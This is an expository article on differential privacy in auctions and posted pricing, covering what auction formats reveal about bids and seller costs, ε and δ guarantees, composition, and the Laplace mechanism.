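# Differential privacy in auctions and pricing: limiting what a mechanism reveals to its participants

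## Auctions, posted prices and what their outcomes give away

Differential privacy in auctions and pricing is the study of selling rules whose results reveal only a limited, measured amount about the private numbers behind them. These numbers include what each buyer would pay and the seller's supply cost, lowest acceptable price and estimate of demand. A useful selling rule depends on at least some of them, so prices and allocations carry information about them, and a participant who understands the rule can often work backwards from the result. Differential privacy limits this inference by randomizing the result in a measured way. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 2006 for databases of personal records, and Pai and Roth (2018), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, trace its first use in auction design to work from 2007.

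### Selling rules and truthful bidding

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome, such as who gets a good and who pays what. A participant's type is the private information they hold that matters to the outcome. In most of this subject, the type is a single number, the value, meaning the most that person would pay. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) gave the standard formal version of a mechanism. Bidders confidentially report their values to the seller, and two functions of those reports determine each bidder's probability of getting the object and expected payment. Utility is value minus payment. Someone who values a painting at 10 and gets it for 8 has a utility of 2, and someone who doesn't get it and pays nothing has a utility of 0.

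A mechanism is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Myerson's condition is weaker, requiring only that honesty be a bidder's best choice on average, given what the bidder believes about the others. A mechanism is individually rational if a truthful participant does not expect to lose by taking part, and ex post individually rational if a truthful participant never loses money, whatever the outcome. For example, a bidder who expects to gain 3 from an auction before paying an entry fee of 1 is right to enter, but loses 1 if someone else wins.

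The simplest truthful mechanism is a posted price, a take-it-or-leave-it offer. At a price of 0.60, a buyer with a value of 0.75 buys and gains 0.15, while a buyer with a value of 0.50 does not buy. Neither can change the price by lying. If values follow a known distribution, the expected revenue from one buyer is the price times the probability that the buyer's value is at least that high. The price that maximizes this revenue is called the monopoly price. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price r has an expected revenue of r(1 − r), which peaks at 1/4 when r = 1/2 (Roughgarden 2016, *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*).

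With several bidders, the seller can let competition set the price. In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 10, 8 and 3, the winner pays 8. Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, explain briefly why bidding one's value is best. Suppose the winner values the item at 10. Lowering the bid to 9 would leave the price at 8, while lowering it to 7 would lose the item and a gain of 2. Bidding above 10 changes the outcome only if it beats a rival who also bid above 10, and beating a bid of 12, for example, would mean a loss of 2.

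A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, is not truthful, because anyone who bids their full value gains nothing by winning. Bidders therefore bid less than their value. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Riley and Samuelson's formula has each bidding half their value. First-price and second-price auctions both have open counterparts. In a descending auction, the price falls until somebody claims the item. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* gives the example of Royal FloraHolland, which uses clocks to count down flower prices every weekday. In an ascending auction, as in art sales, the price rises until one bidder remains.

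Sellers often set a reserve price, below which they will not sell. In a second-price auction, the winner then pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller earns 1/3 on average without a reserve. With a reserve of 1/2, there is a 1/4 chance that both values fall below it and the seller earns nothing, a 1/2 chance that exactly one exceeds it and that bidder pays 1/2, and a 1/4 chance that both exceed it and the winner pays the lower value, which averages 2/3. Average revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, a quarter more than without the reserve. Roughgarden notes that no truthful auction can do better in this setting.

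The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price idea to many goods. As Ausubel and Milgrom describe it in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, bidders report what each bundle of goods is worth to them, the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because of their presence. This payment is A − B, where A is the highest total value the other bidders could reach if the winner had stayed away, and B is the total value they get in the chosen allocation. The payment is easy to compute when the goods are identical units. For example, a bidder who wins two units pays 23 if the highest rejected bids of the others are 12 and 11. Bidders have reason to report truthfully because a winner's utility equals their own value plus B, minus A. They can't influence A, and their own value plus B is the total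 value of the allocation, which the auctioneer maximizes if they report honestly.

The VCG rule can leave the seller with no revenue even when bids are high. Suppose one bidder offers $2 billion for two spectrum licences together, and two others each offer $2 billion for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win. If either winner were absent, the other bidders could get at most $2 billion in value, the same as they get with that winner present, so both winners pay zero. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this decisive against VCG for most practical sales.

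### What bids give away, and to whom

All these rules use bidders' private values, and the format determines who learns some of them. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2026) models an auctioneer who questions bidders privately, one at a time, and remembers every answer. Bidders see only their own exchange with the auctioneer, whether they won, and what they paid. Losers learn more if the sale publishes the winning price or lets everyone hear the bidding. The results for the four common formats are as follows.

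| Format | The auctioneer learns | The winner learns | A loser learns | On the Privacy Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | every bid | that the others' values are lower | that the winner's value is higher | yes |
| Descending | the winner's bid, and that the rest are lower | that the others' values are lower | the winning bid | yes |
| Sealed second-price | every value | the second-highest value, from the payment | that the winner's value is higher | no |
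| Ascending | every losing value, and a minimum for the winner's | the second-highest value, from the payment | that the winner's value is higher | yes |

Even when bidders shade their bids in a first-price auction, higher values lead to higher bids, so anyone who sees a bid and knows the bidding strategy can work out the bidder's value. In the two-bidder example above, a bid of 0.35 means a value of 0.70.

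Sealed first-price and descending auctions give the item to the same bidder at the same price. In a descending auction, the losers don't have to tell the auctioneer what they would have paid, but they all know the winning bid when the auction ends. Gao and Tang prove that this trade-off extends beyond these two formats. Their smallest example has two bidders, each with a value of 0 or 1. A bidder with value 0 bids 0, a bidder with value 1 bids 1/2, and ties go to bidder 1. If bidder 1's value is 1, bidder 1 wins at 1/2 whatever bidder 2's value is. Asking bidder 2 would then reveal a value the auctioneer doesn't need, but if the auctioneer doesn't ask, bidder 2 can infer that bidder 1's value is 1.

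The general theorem covers deterministic protocols, meaning sequences of questions with no coin flips, no cryptography and no outside mediator. Take one bidder with two possible values, and suppose three things:

- Against some set of rivals' values, it makes no difference to the outcome which of the two values the bidder has.
- Against some other set, it does make a difference.
- With one of the two values, the bidder's own result is the same against both sets of rivals.

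Then any protocol that carries out the selling rule must reveal something unnecessary, either to the auctioneer about this bidder or to this bidder about the rivals. As in the small example, the auctioneer has to ask the bidder a question when the answer matters. If the auctioneer skips the question when the answer does not matter, the bidder notices the difference. First-price rules meet the conditions for every bidder when there are at least four possible values and everyone bids by the same strategy. Second-price rules meet them with at least three bidders and five possible values.

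If some leakage is unavoidable, a designer can still avoid unnecessary leakage. A protocol lies on what Gao and Tang call the Privacy Frontier if no other protocol for the same selling rule reveals less to somebody without revealing more to somebody else. The sealed second-price auction is not on this frontier. Suppose values run from 1 to 4 and a bidder with a value of 4 wins at a price of 2. The auctioneer learns that the winner's value is 4 rather than 3, although the outcome would be the same in either case. An ascending auction stops before revealing which it is, and bidders learn exactly what they would have learned from the sealed version. So a designer who cares about privacy and wants second-price outcomes has a reason to prefer the ascending format, at least under these assumptions.

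An auctioneer can also combine descending and sealed-bid auctions. One way is to lower the price to a threshold and then switch to sealed bids, which shields the losers from the auctioneer when the winning bid is high and shields bidders from one another when it is low. Another is to collect sealed bids from everyone except one "holdout", then offer that bidder a falling price with the best sealed bid as a secret floor. This protects the holdout from both the auctioneer and the other bidders, but leaves the other bidders less protected.

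Hiding bids from the auctioneer can also make it possible for the auctioneer to cheat undetected, a problem Gao and Tang set aside by assuming an auctioneer who follows the rules. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) drops that assumption. In a second-price sale to bidders with values of 100, 10 and 1, suppose the seller starts at the top and asks whether each value is at least some falling threshold. The low bidder's value stays hidden, but the seller learns of the 100 before finding the price of 10, and can charge 100 instead. The winner cannot tell this from an honest sale against a rival who also had a value of 100, and the losers see nothing unusual. An ascending sale can remove the incentive to cheat in this way if the seller has to sell, but it reveals the low bidder's value, because that bidder accepts a price of 1 and refuses 2. Nakamura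 and Okamoto prove that with at least three bidders and three possible values, no deterministic protocol with private questions can both hide how far losing values lie below the second price and prevent the seller from profiting by an undetectable deviation.

Bidders' behaviour suggests that they care a good deal about what an auction reveals. Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, attribute the rarity of sealed second-price auctions largely to fear of cheating and bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values. In a passage quoted by Gao and Tang, they explain how honest bidding can hurt a firm. Competitors can learn how far ahead its technology is, and those it must negotiate with afterwards, such as drilling contractors and rig owners after an oil lease auction, can learn exactly how much it can concede. The auctioneer can also hurt bidders by using this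 year's bids to set next year's reserve price. Even a government that gains nothing from knowing the bids may regret learning them. A New Zealand spectrum auction revealed a large gap between what a winner would have paid and what it did pay, and the public blamed the government.

### What a price gives away about the seller

On the seller's side, a single posted price can be enough. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as before, and each unit costs the seller c. At a price r the expected profit from one buyer is (r − c)(1 − r). The derivative with respect to r is 1 + c − 2r, which is zero at

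r = (1 + c)/2.

A buyer who knows the distribution and believes that the seller is maximizing profit can calculate the seller's cost from the price r, as c = 2r − 1. A price of 0.70 reveals a cost of 0.40. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) open *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* with this kind of inference and point out that the cost may be a trade secret. They add that participants in more complex sales might work out the seller's inventory or production capacity, or whether the seller is after revenue or the general welfare.

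The inference is only as accurate as the buyer's knowledge of demand. If values run from 0 to 1.2, the best price is (1.2 + c)/2, so a price of 0.70 implies a cost of 0.20. A buyer who assumed a top value of 1 would infer a cost of 0.40, twice the true figure. Buyers' uncertainty about demand gives some protection to a seller in an obscure market, but little to one whose large customers study demand as closely as the seller does.

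Reserve prices reveal the seller's own value for the object in the same way. Riley and Samuelson show that the best reserve is always strictly above that value and does not depend on the number of bidders. For evenly spread values it is again (1 + c)/2, where c is now the seller's own value, so an observer can work out c from the reserve without knowing how many bidders took part. The classic theory does not address this problem, because Myerson assumes that every bidder already knows the seller's value.

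A reserve price can also expose the seller's estimate of demand and, through it, information about bidders. In a 2008 field experiment that Roughgarden describes, Yahoo used past bids to estimate the best reserve for each of roughly half a million search keywords, then set the actual reserve halfway between that estimate and the old level of $0.10. Revenue rose by several percent. An advertiser who knew the procedure and saw a reserve of $0.25 could deduce an estimate of $0.40, which summarized other advertisers' bids.

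The seller could keep the reserve price secret. Riley and Samuelson find that, in theory, doing so in a second-price auction does not change the bids, the best reserve or expected revenue. But someone has to hold the secret reserve, and that person may leak it. Canetti and colleagues retell the story of Goethe, who wanted to find out what his publisher would pay for a poem and left a sealed reserve price with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

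### Secret computation, public results

Cryptography can replace a trusted intermediary such as a lawyer. With secure multiparty computation, bidders jointly compute the winner and the price without showing anyone their bids, and an agricultural auction has been run this way. Zero-knowledge proofs let a seller commit to a hidden mechanism and later prove that the outcome followed from it. Gao and Tang list three practical limits of these tools: participants must understand or trust the scheme, advances in quantum computing may weaken it, and the extra computing time can be prohibitive in spectrum auctions, where every round involves solving a hard problem quickly.

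The more basic limit is that cryptography protects secrecy during the computation but does not prevent inference from the announced outcome. Canetti and colleagues explicitly take as their standard of secrecy a perfectly discreet mediator, under whom participants still learn the outcome and whatever follows from it. Suppose such a mediator holds the seller's price of 0.70. A buyer who declares a value of 0.80 gets the good, sees the price and deduces that the seller's cost is 0.40. A buyer who declares 0.60 learns only that the price is higher, but can still deduce that the cost is above 0.20. Similarly, the winner of a second-price auction who pays 8 learns a rival's bid, even if the computation was secure.

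Posted prices computed from private bids have the same weakness. If three buyers value a unit at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, a single price of 0.4 sells three units and earns 1.2, compared with 1.0 at a price of 0.5 and 0.9 at a price of 0.9. If the third buyer's value were 0.3, the best price would be 0.5. The best single price always equals some buyer's value, because the seller could raise a price between two values to the higher one without losing a sale. An observer who knows the first two values and sees a price of 0.4 can therefore infer that the third is exactly 0.4.

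Differential privacy addresses this second problem by requiring that changing one person's report barely alter the probability of any outcome, so that no outcome is strong evidence about that report. It changes the selling rule itself, whereas Gao and Tang keep the rule fixed and vary the questions used to carry it out. A seller can combine differential privacy with cryptography, which would hide the bids during the computation, while the randomness in the selling rule limits what the price reveals.

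A designer therefore has to decide what to protect and from whom. The protected information could be a losing bid, how much more the winner would have paid, the seller's cost or the seller's demand estimate, and a format that hides one of these may do nothing to hide another. Gao and Tang suggest that rivals may be the main concern in a one-off procurement contract, while the auctioneer may be the main concern when the same seller returns with new goods each month and can adjust the reserve price.

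Hiding the seller's cost reduces profit, as the pricing example shows. With a unit cost of 0.40, the seller's expected profit per buyer at price r is 0.09 − (r − 0.70)². A seller who always posts 0.50 reveals nothing about the cost but earns only 0.05, a loss of 44 percent. A seller who draws the price at random between 0.65 and 0.75 never loses more than 3 percent, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. A buyer who knows about the random draw and sees 0.70 can then place the cost only between 0.30 and 0.50. This is not differential privacy, because the buyer can still rule out every cost outside that range with certainty. To prevent this, the seller needs noise that leaves every price possible whatever the cost, which will usually reduce profit further.

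## How to state a differential privacy guarantee for an auction or a price

The random price between 0.65 and 0.75 falls short of a property that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, an update of their 2006 paper, define as follows. Take a randomized mechanism M and two neighbouring inputs x and x′, meaning inputs that differ only in the one item the designer wants to protect, such as one bidder's bid. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of outcomes,

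Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Changing one bid can multiply the probability of any outcome or set of outcomes by at most e^ε. Since x and x′ can swap places, the change can't divide the probability by more than e^ε either. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If the seller posts a price below 0.50 with probability 20% given one bid, that probability must stay between 18.1% and 22.1% for any other bid the same bidder could have made. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random draws, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about how bidders' values are distributed.

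Under ε-differential privacy, an outcome that is possible for one input must also be possible for its neighbours. Dwork and colleagues point out that a deterministic mechanism can satisfy the definition only if its output is the same for every input. Second-price auctions and best-single-price rules are deterministic and their outcomes depend on the bids, so they fail the definition for every ε.

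In the earlier pricing example, the seller can satisfy ε-differential privacy by choosing the price at random. With buyers at 0.9 and 0.5, the best price was 0.4 if the third buyer's value was 0.4, and 0.5 if it was 0.3. Suppose the seller posts whichever of these two prices earns more with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise posts the other one. At ε = 1, these probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. Changing one buyer's value either leaves them the same or swaps them between the two prices. A swap changes each price's probability by a factor of exactly e, the most that ε = 1 allows. With a third value of 0.4, average revenue falls from 1.2 to about 1.15.

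Pai and Roth put the definition in a form that suits economics. For every function u that assigns a non-negative number to each outcome,

E[u(M(x))] ≤ e^ε × E[u(M(x′))].

The two forms are equivalent. The first follows from the second if u is 1 on the outcomes in S and 0 elsewhere, since the expected value of u is then the probability of S. The second follows from the first because an expected value is a sum of outcome probabilities with non-negative weights, so if no probability grows by more than a factor of e^ε, neither does the sum.

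The function u can include consequences that come long after the sale. Suppose an oil company expects to earn $2 million from later negotiations with contractors who will have read the auction result. At ε = 0.1, a different bid could change what the contractors read, but the expected profit would stay between $1.81 million and $2.21 million. If u measures harm instead, the expected harm grows by at most 10.5%. But u can't mix gains and losses. An even chance of gaining 100 or losing 99 is worth 0.5 on average. At ε = 0.1, the chance of the gain could rise to 52.5%, which would raise the average to about 5.5.

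### From ε to an observer's beliefs

Suppose an observer knows every bid except one, and thinks the input is x with probability p and x′ with probability 1 − p. After the observer sees outcome o, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(x | o) = p Pr(o | x) / [p Pr(o | x) + (1 − p) Pr(o | x′)].

Dividing top and bottom by Pr(o | x) leaves the ratio Pr(o | x′)/Pr(o | x) as the only trace of the mechanism. That ratio is at least e^−ε, so

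Pr(x | o) ≤ p / [p + (1 − p)e^−ε].

For an observer who starts at 50%, the upper limit is 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 73.1% at ε = 1. The lower limits are 47.5% and 26.9%.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10.9% | 52.5% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 15.5% | 62.2% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23.2% | 73.1% | 96.1% |
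| 2 | 7.39 | 45.1% | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 148 | 94.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The two-price rule reaches the limit exactly. If an observer thinks the third buyer's value is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.3, and then sees a price of 0.4 at ε = 1, they should put the probability that the value is 0.4 at 73.1%. Other mechanisms stay below the limit. In *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note this for a mechanism that adds Laplace noise. They also prove that the belief limits are equivalent to the definition, so a mechanism that stays within the limits for every target and every starting belief is ε-differentially private.

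The table also shows why ε can't be read directly as a risk. The same ε = 2 takes one observer's belief from 10% to 45% and another's from 90% to 98.5%. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, as does much of the field. A designer who doesn't want to guess starting beliefs can use the largest possible shift in percentage points, which Kazan and colleagues work out as (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). This is 2.5 points at ε = 0.1 and 24.5 points at ε = 1, where the observer moves from 37.8% to 62.2%.

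Kazan and colleagues assume an observer who already knows every bid but one, because this isolates what the remaining bid adds. An observer who knows less can sometimes learn more from the same price, because the price may also contain information about bidders in general.

### What δ permits

A weaker version of the guarantee, (ε,δ)-differential privacy, adds a small slack:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

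A guarantee with δ = 0 is usually called "pure", and one with δ > 0 "approximate". Designers allow δ > 0 because pure privacy can greatly reduce accuracy, and because some convenient kinds of noise, such as noise drawn from a bell curve, satisfy only the approximate version. When δ ≥ 1, every mechanism satisfies the condition, so it guarantees no privacy.

With δ > 0, outcomes that are impossible under x′ can occur under x, as long as their total probability is at most δ. Such an outcome can reveal a bid completely. For example, an auction house might publish each bidder's name and bid with probability 0.001, independently, and otherwise publish nothing. One bidder's report changes the probability of any result by at most 0.001, so this rule satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. With 10,000 bidders, it exposes ten of them on average. Dwork and colleagues discuss a mechanism of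 this kind and reject its "lottery" philosophy. The remedy is to make δ much smaller than one divided by the number of participants.

Kazan and colleagues warn that it is wrong to describe approximate privacy as pure privacy that holds with probability 1 − δ, as people often do. Suppose a seller posts the higher of two prices with probability 50.05% if a certain bid is high and 49.95% if it is low. The gap is 0.001, so the rule satisfies approximate privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. But pure privacy with ε = 0 would require each price to have the same probability whether the bid is high or low, so the rule slightly violates the pure condition whichever price is posted.

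The belief limits still hold in a weaker form. In an example from Kazan and colleagues, a manager is initially 50% sure that a particular employee gave a critical answer in a staff survey, then sees noisy counts from the survey, released at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. With at least 99% probability, the manager's final belief lies between 48% and 52%, rounded to the nearest percentage point. In simulations with bell-curve noise, Sørensen and colleagues found that limits of this type failed at rates several orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum.

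### Reusing, repeating and colluding

By the post-processing property, further analysis of a differentially private outcome can't weaken its guarantee, provided the analysis doesn't use the bids again. Suppose an analyst turns the posted price into a forecast with a function g, and let T be any set of forecasts. The forecast falls in T exactly when the price falls in S, the set of prices that g maps into T. The probability of S changes by a factor of at most e^ε between neighbouring inputs, so the probability of T does too. If g uses random draws of its own, the argument holds for each possible draw and therefore on average. The same bound applies even if the analyst is a rival with unlimited computing power and a full history of the industry.

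When a seller uses the same bids more than once, the ε values add up. If the seller computes price a at ε₁ and then price b at ε₂, the probability of seeing both is the probability of a times the probability of b given a. Changing one bid changes these probabilities by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, and their product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This holds even if the seller designs the second rule after seeing the first price. A seller who collects bids once and computes a fresh price from them on ten days, at ε = 0.1 each time, has given a guarantee of ε = 1. An observer who starts out 50% confident in a claim about one bid can become at most 73.1% confident after seeing all ten prices, compared with 52.5% after seeing one. The ε values also add when two auction houses share customers, even if the houses never coordinate.

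Adding the ε values overstates the privacy loss over a long sequence of releases. Kazan and colleagues consider releases at ε = 0.05 each and an observer whose initial belief is 50%. With addition, the limit on the observer's belief passes 80% after 28 releases. With sharper theorems, which require a small δ and give belief limits that hold with 95% probability, it passes 80% after 51 releases or, in the best case, 96.

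Exact statistics don't allow this kind of accounting. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a differencing attack that needs only two answers about large groups. If an auction house announces that 412 bidders offered at least $1,000, then deletes one firm's record and announces 411, anyone can conclude that the firm offered at least $1,000. Withholding the second figure isn't safe either, because a refusal can also reveal information.

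The third property is that the guarantee extends to groups but weakens as they grow. If k bidders change their bids together, the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most e^(kε), because changing the bids one at a time takes k steps and each step changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, a ring of five bidders can change the probability of any price by a factor of up to 1.65. By the same calculation, a secret shared by the whole ring is protected at ε = 0.5, rather than the 0.1 that applies to a single bid.

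Group privacy also implies that ε can be too small. With 100 bidders and ε = 0.001, replacing every bid changes the probability of any price by at most a factor of 1.105. The seller would then draw the price from nearly the same distribution whether bids were high or low. Dwork and colleagues conclude that ε must be at least about one divided by the number of participants for the output to be useful.

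### Choosing the neighbours

A claim that a price "satisfies ε = 0.1" is incomplete unless the designer also states which inputs count as neighbours and which observer sees which output.

A differential privacy guarantee depends on which inputs count as neighbours. For Dwork and colleagues, neighbouring inputs differ in whether one person is included, while Pai and Roth keep the list of participants fixed and let one of them report something different. Replacing a bid is the same as removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a bidder gives 2ε for replacement. A replacement guarantee doesn't imply an add-or-remove guarantee, because replacement never changes the number of bidders and the mechanism may therefore announce that number exactly. If a firm wants to hide that it bid at all, perhaps because it is entering a new market, the designer needs add-or-remove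 neighbours or has to treat "no bid" as one of the possible bids.

The designer must also decide how much of a person's activity may differ between neighbours. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses the term *event-level privacy* for a narrow choice in which the inputs differ in one event, such as a single transaction. This is enough to protect someone who buys one house in ten years, but an advertiser who enters 1,000 auctions a day gets much less protection. If each bid has ε = 0.1 and all 1,000 bids feed into the published prices, the group property gives the advertiser ε = 100 for the day, and e^100 is about 3 × 10⁴³. The guarantee for each bid still holds, but it places no practical limit on what an observer can learn about the advertiser's budget or strategy.

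Kazan and colleagues quantify a milder version of this mistake. In their example, an organization publishes daily statistics about the users of a subscription service, and its guarantee treats inputs as neighbours if they differ in one user's data for one day. The daily privacy loss is small, but subscriptions last a year, so the same people appear in the statistics every day. An observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone subscribes could become up to 83% sure after a week and 96% sure after a month, with both limits holding with 99% probability. These worst-case figures assume the observer knows all the other subscribers, which a real observer rarely does, but readers can't see even this worst case from the daily privacy loss alone.

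A guarantee can also protect the wrong private parameter. The earlier posted price of (1 + c)/2 doesn't depend on any bid, so it satisfies ε = 0 for every bidder, but it reveals the seller's cost c. To protect c, the guarantee has to treat inputs with different costs as neighbours. If any two costs count as neighbours, the seller has to use almost the same price distribution at every cost. Guarantees for a single number therefore usually let protection weaken as the two values being compared move further apart.

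### Choosing the observer and the output

The output in the definition has to include everything the observer sees. In the two-price example, suppose the seller chooses the price with an ε = 1 differentially private mechanism, then publishes the number of units sold. The observer knows that the other two buyers, with values of 0.9 and 0.5, will buy at either price. If the price is 0.4 and three units sell, the third buyer's value must be 0.4 rather than 0.3. The outcome "price 0.4, three units" has probability 73.1% if that value is 0.4 and zero if it is 0.3, so no finite ε bounds their ratio.

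Post-processing doesn't protect the sales figure, because the seller computes it from the values as well as the price. In Pai and Roth's posted-price auction, the price can also be private even though a list of buyers is not. If the seller cancels the sale only when the bids are low, the cancellation is also part of the output.

Applying the guarantee to the full public result would defeat the purpose of an auction for a single scarce item. Suppose a seller of one painting publishes the winner's name, and the whole result must satisfy ε = 0.1. If a bidder's lowest bid would win with probability 10%, no higher bid can raise that probability above 11.1%. The usual solution is joint differential privacy, which limits only what the other participants see and lets a bidder's own result depend fully on that bidder's report.

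The seller may be the observer who matters most. A guarantee about published prices doesn't protect bidders from a seller who keeps the original bids, or from a thief who copies them. Local differential privacy addresses this by randomizing each person's data before the seller stores them, usually with a greater loss of accuracy.

A usable statement for a weekly wholesale auction might read: "For any two histories that differ in all of one firm's bids during a calendar year, including whether it bid, the probability of any sequence of 52 published prices differs by a factor of at most e^0.5. The guarantee covers observers who see the prices but not the sales records." A reader can check each part of this statement and see that it does not cover the auctioneer, the seller's costs or a firm's bids over two years.

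### Inferences that remain

Differential privacy aims to ensure that an observer learns nearly the same thing about a person whether or not that person's data is used, though the observer may still learn something about them. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) formalizes this by showing that, whatever else the observer knows, including one person's data changes the probability the observer assigns to any statement by at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 that is about 10 percentage points. At ε = 1 the expression exceeds 1, so this particular bound is uninformative.

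In Dwork and Roth's version of the standard illustration, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premium rises. It would have risen just as much if the smoker had not taken part. Nissim and Wood (2017) give figures for a similar case. Gertrude, a 65-year-old coffee drinker, has $100,000 of life insurance. Her insurer puts her risk of dying next year at 1%, so it charges her $1,000. If a study finds a 2% risk for women of her age who drink coffee, her premium rises to $2,000 whether or not she took part. She worries that the study might also reveal something specific to her, such as a 50% risk, which would raise her premium to $50,000. With ε = 0.01, taking part can raise the insurer's estimate from 2% to at most 2.02%, and her premium to at most $2,020.

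Similarly, a shop may learn from past sales, under a strict privacy guarantee, that customers in one district will pay 0.8 rather than 0.5, and may raise its price there. Customers in that district would then pay more, even if they had never bought from the shop. The guarantee therefore only partly helps a bidder who mainly fears a higher price next year, by ensuring that their own bid has little effect on that price.

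Correlation between bidders makes these inferences stronger. Firms bidding for an oil lease all estimate the value of the same oil. A differentially private average of 200 bids may show that most firms expect a rich field, and an observer can then guess any one firm's estimate fairly well. Differential privacy allows this because the other 199 bids would have supported almost the same guess. A designer who considers that guess a breach has to either publish much less or protect the whole group, which requires an ε 200 times smaller.

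### A signal that reveals nothing about any one buyer

*Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (Kuwahara and Mikami, 2026) shows that requiring a published signal to be statistically independent of each buyer's value achieves little when the seller also hears from other buyers. This alternative to differential privacy looks stricter because anyone who sees only the signal learns nothing about any individual buyer.

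In this model, a platform observes all the buyers' values and publishes a signal under this constraint. A monopolist with unlimited supply and no production costs then sets prices. For example, if there are two buyers whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the platform can add the two values and publish the fractional part of the sum. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the signal is 0.3.

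The signal alone reveals nothing about buyer 1's value. If that value is 0.7, the signal is 0.3 when buyer 2's value is 0.6, and 0.9 when it is 0.2. Because buyer 2's value is spread evenly over the interval, the signal is too, whatever buyer 1's value is. But the seller also asks buyer 2 for a report. If the signal is 0.3 and buyer 2 reports 0.6, the seller subtracts 0.6 from 0.3 and adds 1 to return to the interval, which recovers buyer 1's value of 0.7. The seller then offers buyer 1 a price of 0.7, and uses buyer 1's report in the same way to offer buyer 2 a price of 0.6. Each buyer's report affects only the other's price, so neither can gain by lying.

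Without the signal, the seller would offer each buyer a price of 0.5 and earn 0.25 from each on average, for a total of 0.5. The buyers would together gain 0.25 on average. With the signal, the seller earns 1 on average and the buyers gain nothing.

Kuwahara and Mikami prove in general that the privacy constraint doesn't change which divisions of the gains from trade are possible. In the two-buyer case, a division is possible whenever the buyers don't lose, the seller earns at least 0.5, and the total is at most 1. Whoever designs the signal chooses among these divisions. The platform can favour the buyers by grouping high values with low ones in the signal, so that the seller's best price is low enough for everyone to buy. The buyers then gain 0.5 between them.

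The full-extraction example relies on buyers reporting honestly even though they gain nothing by it. Each pays exactly their value, so each ends up with zero surplus whatever they report. If buyer 2 reported 0.8 instead of 0.6, the seller would compute 0.5 for buyer 1, who would save 0.2 at no cost to buyer 2. Two friendly buyers could therefore undo the scheme. Kuwahara and Mikami assume that buyers play the honest equilibrium.

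They also identify two changes that remove the effect. The first is to let the seller base a buyer's price only on the signal and that buyer's own report, in which case the seller can do no better than posting 0.5 as before. The second is for the platform to make the signal independent of each buyer's value, even for someone who knows all the other values. If the buyers' values are independent, the signal is then independent of the whole list of values, so the seller has no use for it.

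That stricter condition is differential privacy at ε = 0, with an observer who knows every value but one. A positive ε relaxes it by a measured amount. The fractional sum fails at any ε, since changing buyer 1's value from 0.7 to 0.71 moves the signal from 0.3 to 0.31 with certainty. If the platform instead publishes an ε-differentially private signal, then even when the seller knows buyer 2's honest report, the seller's probability that buyer 1 will accept a price r is at most e^ε(1 − r), so the expected revenue from buyer 1 is at most e^ε/4. At ε = 0.1 this bound is 0.276, compared with expected revenue of 0.25 without a signal and 0.5 with the fractional sum. Above ε = 0.69 the bound exceeds 0.5, so it no longer rules out the seller taking buyer 1's entire expected value.

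## Choosing the noise and setting a price from private bids

A seller who has settled on ε next has to work out how far one bid can move the quantity they want to compute. The sensitivity of a quantity f, written Δ, is the largest such movement over all pairs of neighbouring inputs:

Δ = max |f(x) − f(x′)|.

Suppose bids lie between 0 and 1 and neighbouring inputs differ in the value of one bid. The number of bidders who would pay at least 0.50 has a sensitivity of 1, because changing one bid changes the count by at most 1. The average of 1,000 bids has a sensitivity of 0.001, because changing one bid changes the total by at most 1. The highest bid has a sensitivity of 1, the whole range, because one bid can change from 0 to 1 while all the others are 0.

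The maximum covers every possible set of bids, not just the set the seller received. If the seller measured sensitivity on the actual bids, the amount of noise would depend on those bids and could reveal them.

### Laplace noise

The Laplace mechanism, which Dwork and colleagues introduced along with differential privacy itself, publishes f(x) + Z, where Z is a random number with density

(1/2b) e^(−|z|/b), with b = Δ/ε.

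The density peaks at zero and falls by a constant factor with each unit of distance from it. The scale b is the average size of the noise.

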